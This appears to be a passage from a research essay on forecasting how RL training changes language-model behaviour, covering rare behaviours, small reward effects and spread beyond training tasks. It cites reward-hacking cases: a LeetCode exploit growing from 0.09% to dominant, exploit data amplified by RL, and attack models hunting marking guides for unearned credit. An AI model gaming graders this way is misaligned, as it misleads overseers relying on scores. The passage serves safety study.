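None of the tested forecasts of behavior starts from pretrained weights alone. Beam's forecast starts from an SFT checkpoint, the DPO forecasts start from similar fine-tuned models, and the PoEM experiments start from released models. A forecaster with only a base model would first have to predict the effect of SFT, and any error in that prediction would carry over to the forecast of behavior after RL. In *Countdown-Code*, for example, a small share of exploit examples in the SFT data was enough for RL to make the exploit common in two models.

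### Rare behaviours

Measuring π and g for a behaviour requires examples of it. The LeetCode exploit began at 0.09% of responses, so a sample of 40 groups of 16 responses would contain no examples about 56% of the time. The developer would then have no estimate of g for a behaviour that later came to dominate the model's responses.

Developers can partly work around this by producing the examples themselves. To check some of its professional tasks, Reflection gave attacking models each task and its marking guide and had them look for ways to earn credit without doing the work. The reward for any exploit found this way is known, and so is the sign of g. It is harder to predict how soon the policy will find the same exploit.

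Chance makes the timing even harder to forecast. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, how often the model tried the alternative tool at a given decision during RL barely predicted whether it improved at that decision. Improvement depended on whether the behaviour had started to spread across the run as a whole, and the behaviour's rarity in pretraining determined only how likely that was. A sensible forecast for a rare behaviour is therefore a probability that it will spread, and even a good forecast will sometimes look wrong after a single run.

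### Behaviours that the reward barely affects

If g is zero, Beam's equation predicts no change, but we can't tell from a sample whether g is exactly zero or just small. With 640 rollouts, 20% of which show the behaviour, the standard error of g is about 0.1. A true value of 0.05 would be too small to detect in this sample. In the example with templated answers, it would still raise their share from 20% to 90%, but in 4,000 batches instead of 400. Forecasting a longer run therefore requires detecting smaller reward differences.

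Exact ties are no easier to forecast, because the policy gradient's bias towards the more common behaviour, a KL penalty and small batches can favour different outcomes. We can't tell from g which of these effects will be strongest in the planned run.

### Behaviour outside the training tasks

g has no value for prompts that RL never uses, because the grader never scores responses to them. Beam's habit of asking unnecessary questions spread from tool-use tasks to other conversations. The growth equation could have predicted the habit on the tasks where it earned reward, but not how far it would spread. Likewise, two motives that earn the same reward throughout training can lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

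Analyzing the starting model may help most here. In the experiments with GPT-2, researchers used a model's activations to predict which of two equally rewarded features it would rely on. A similar method might one day show which of two motives a model would learn more easily, but researchers would first need a reliable way to detect motives.

A combined policy like the one Hamidieh and colleagues build could also help. Because it can respond to any prompt, a developer could test it for honesty or sycophancy before paying for the RL run. Hamidieh and colleagues suggest that previewing effects the reward doesn't measure would be most useful, but they haven't yet tested whether their method predicts unintended effects.
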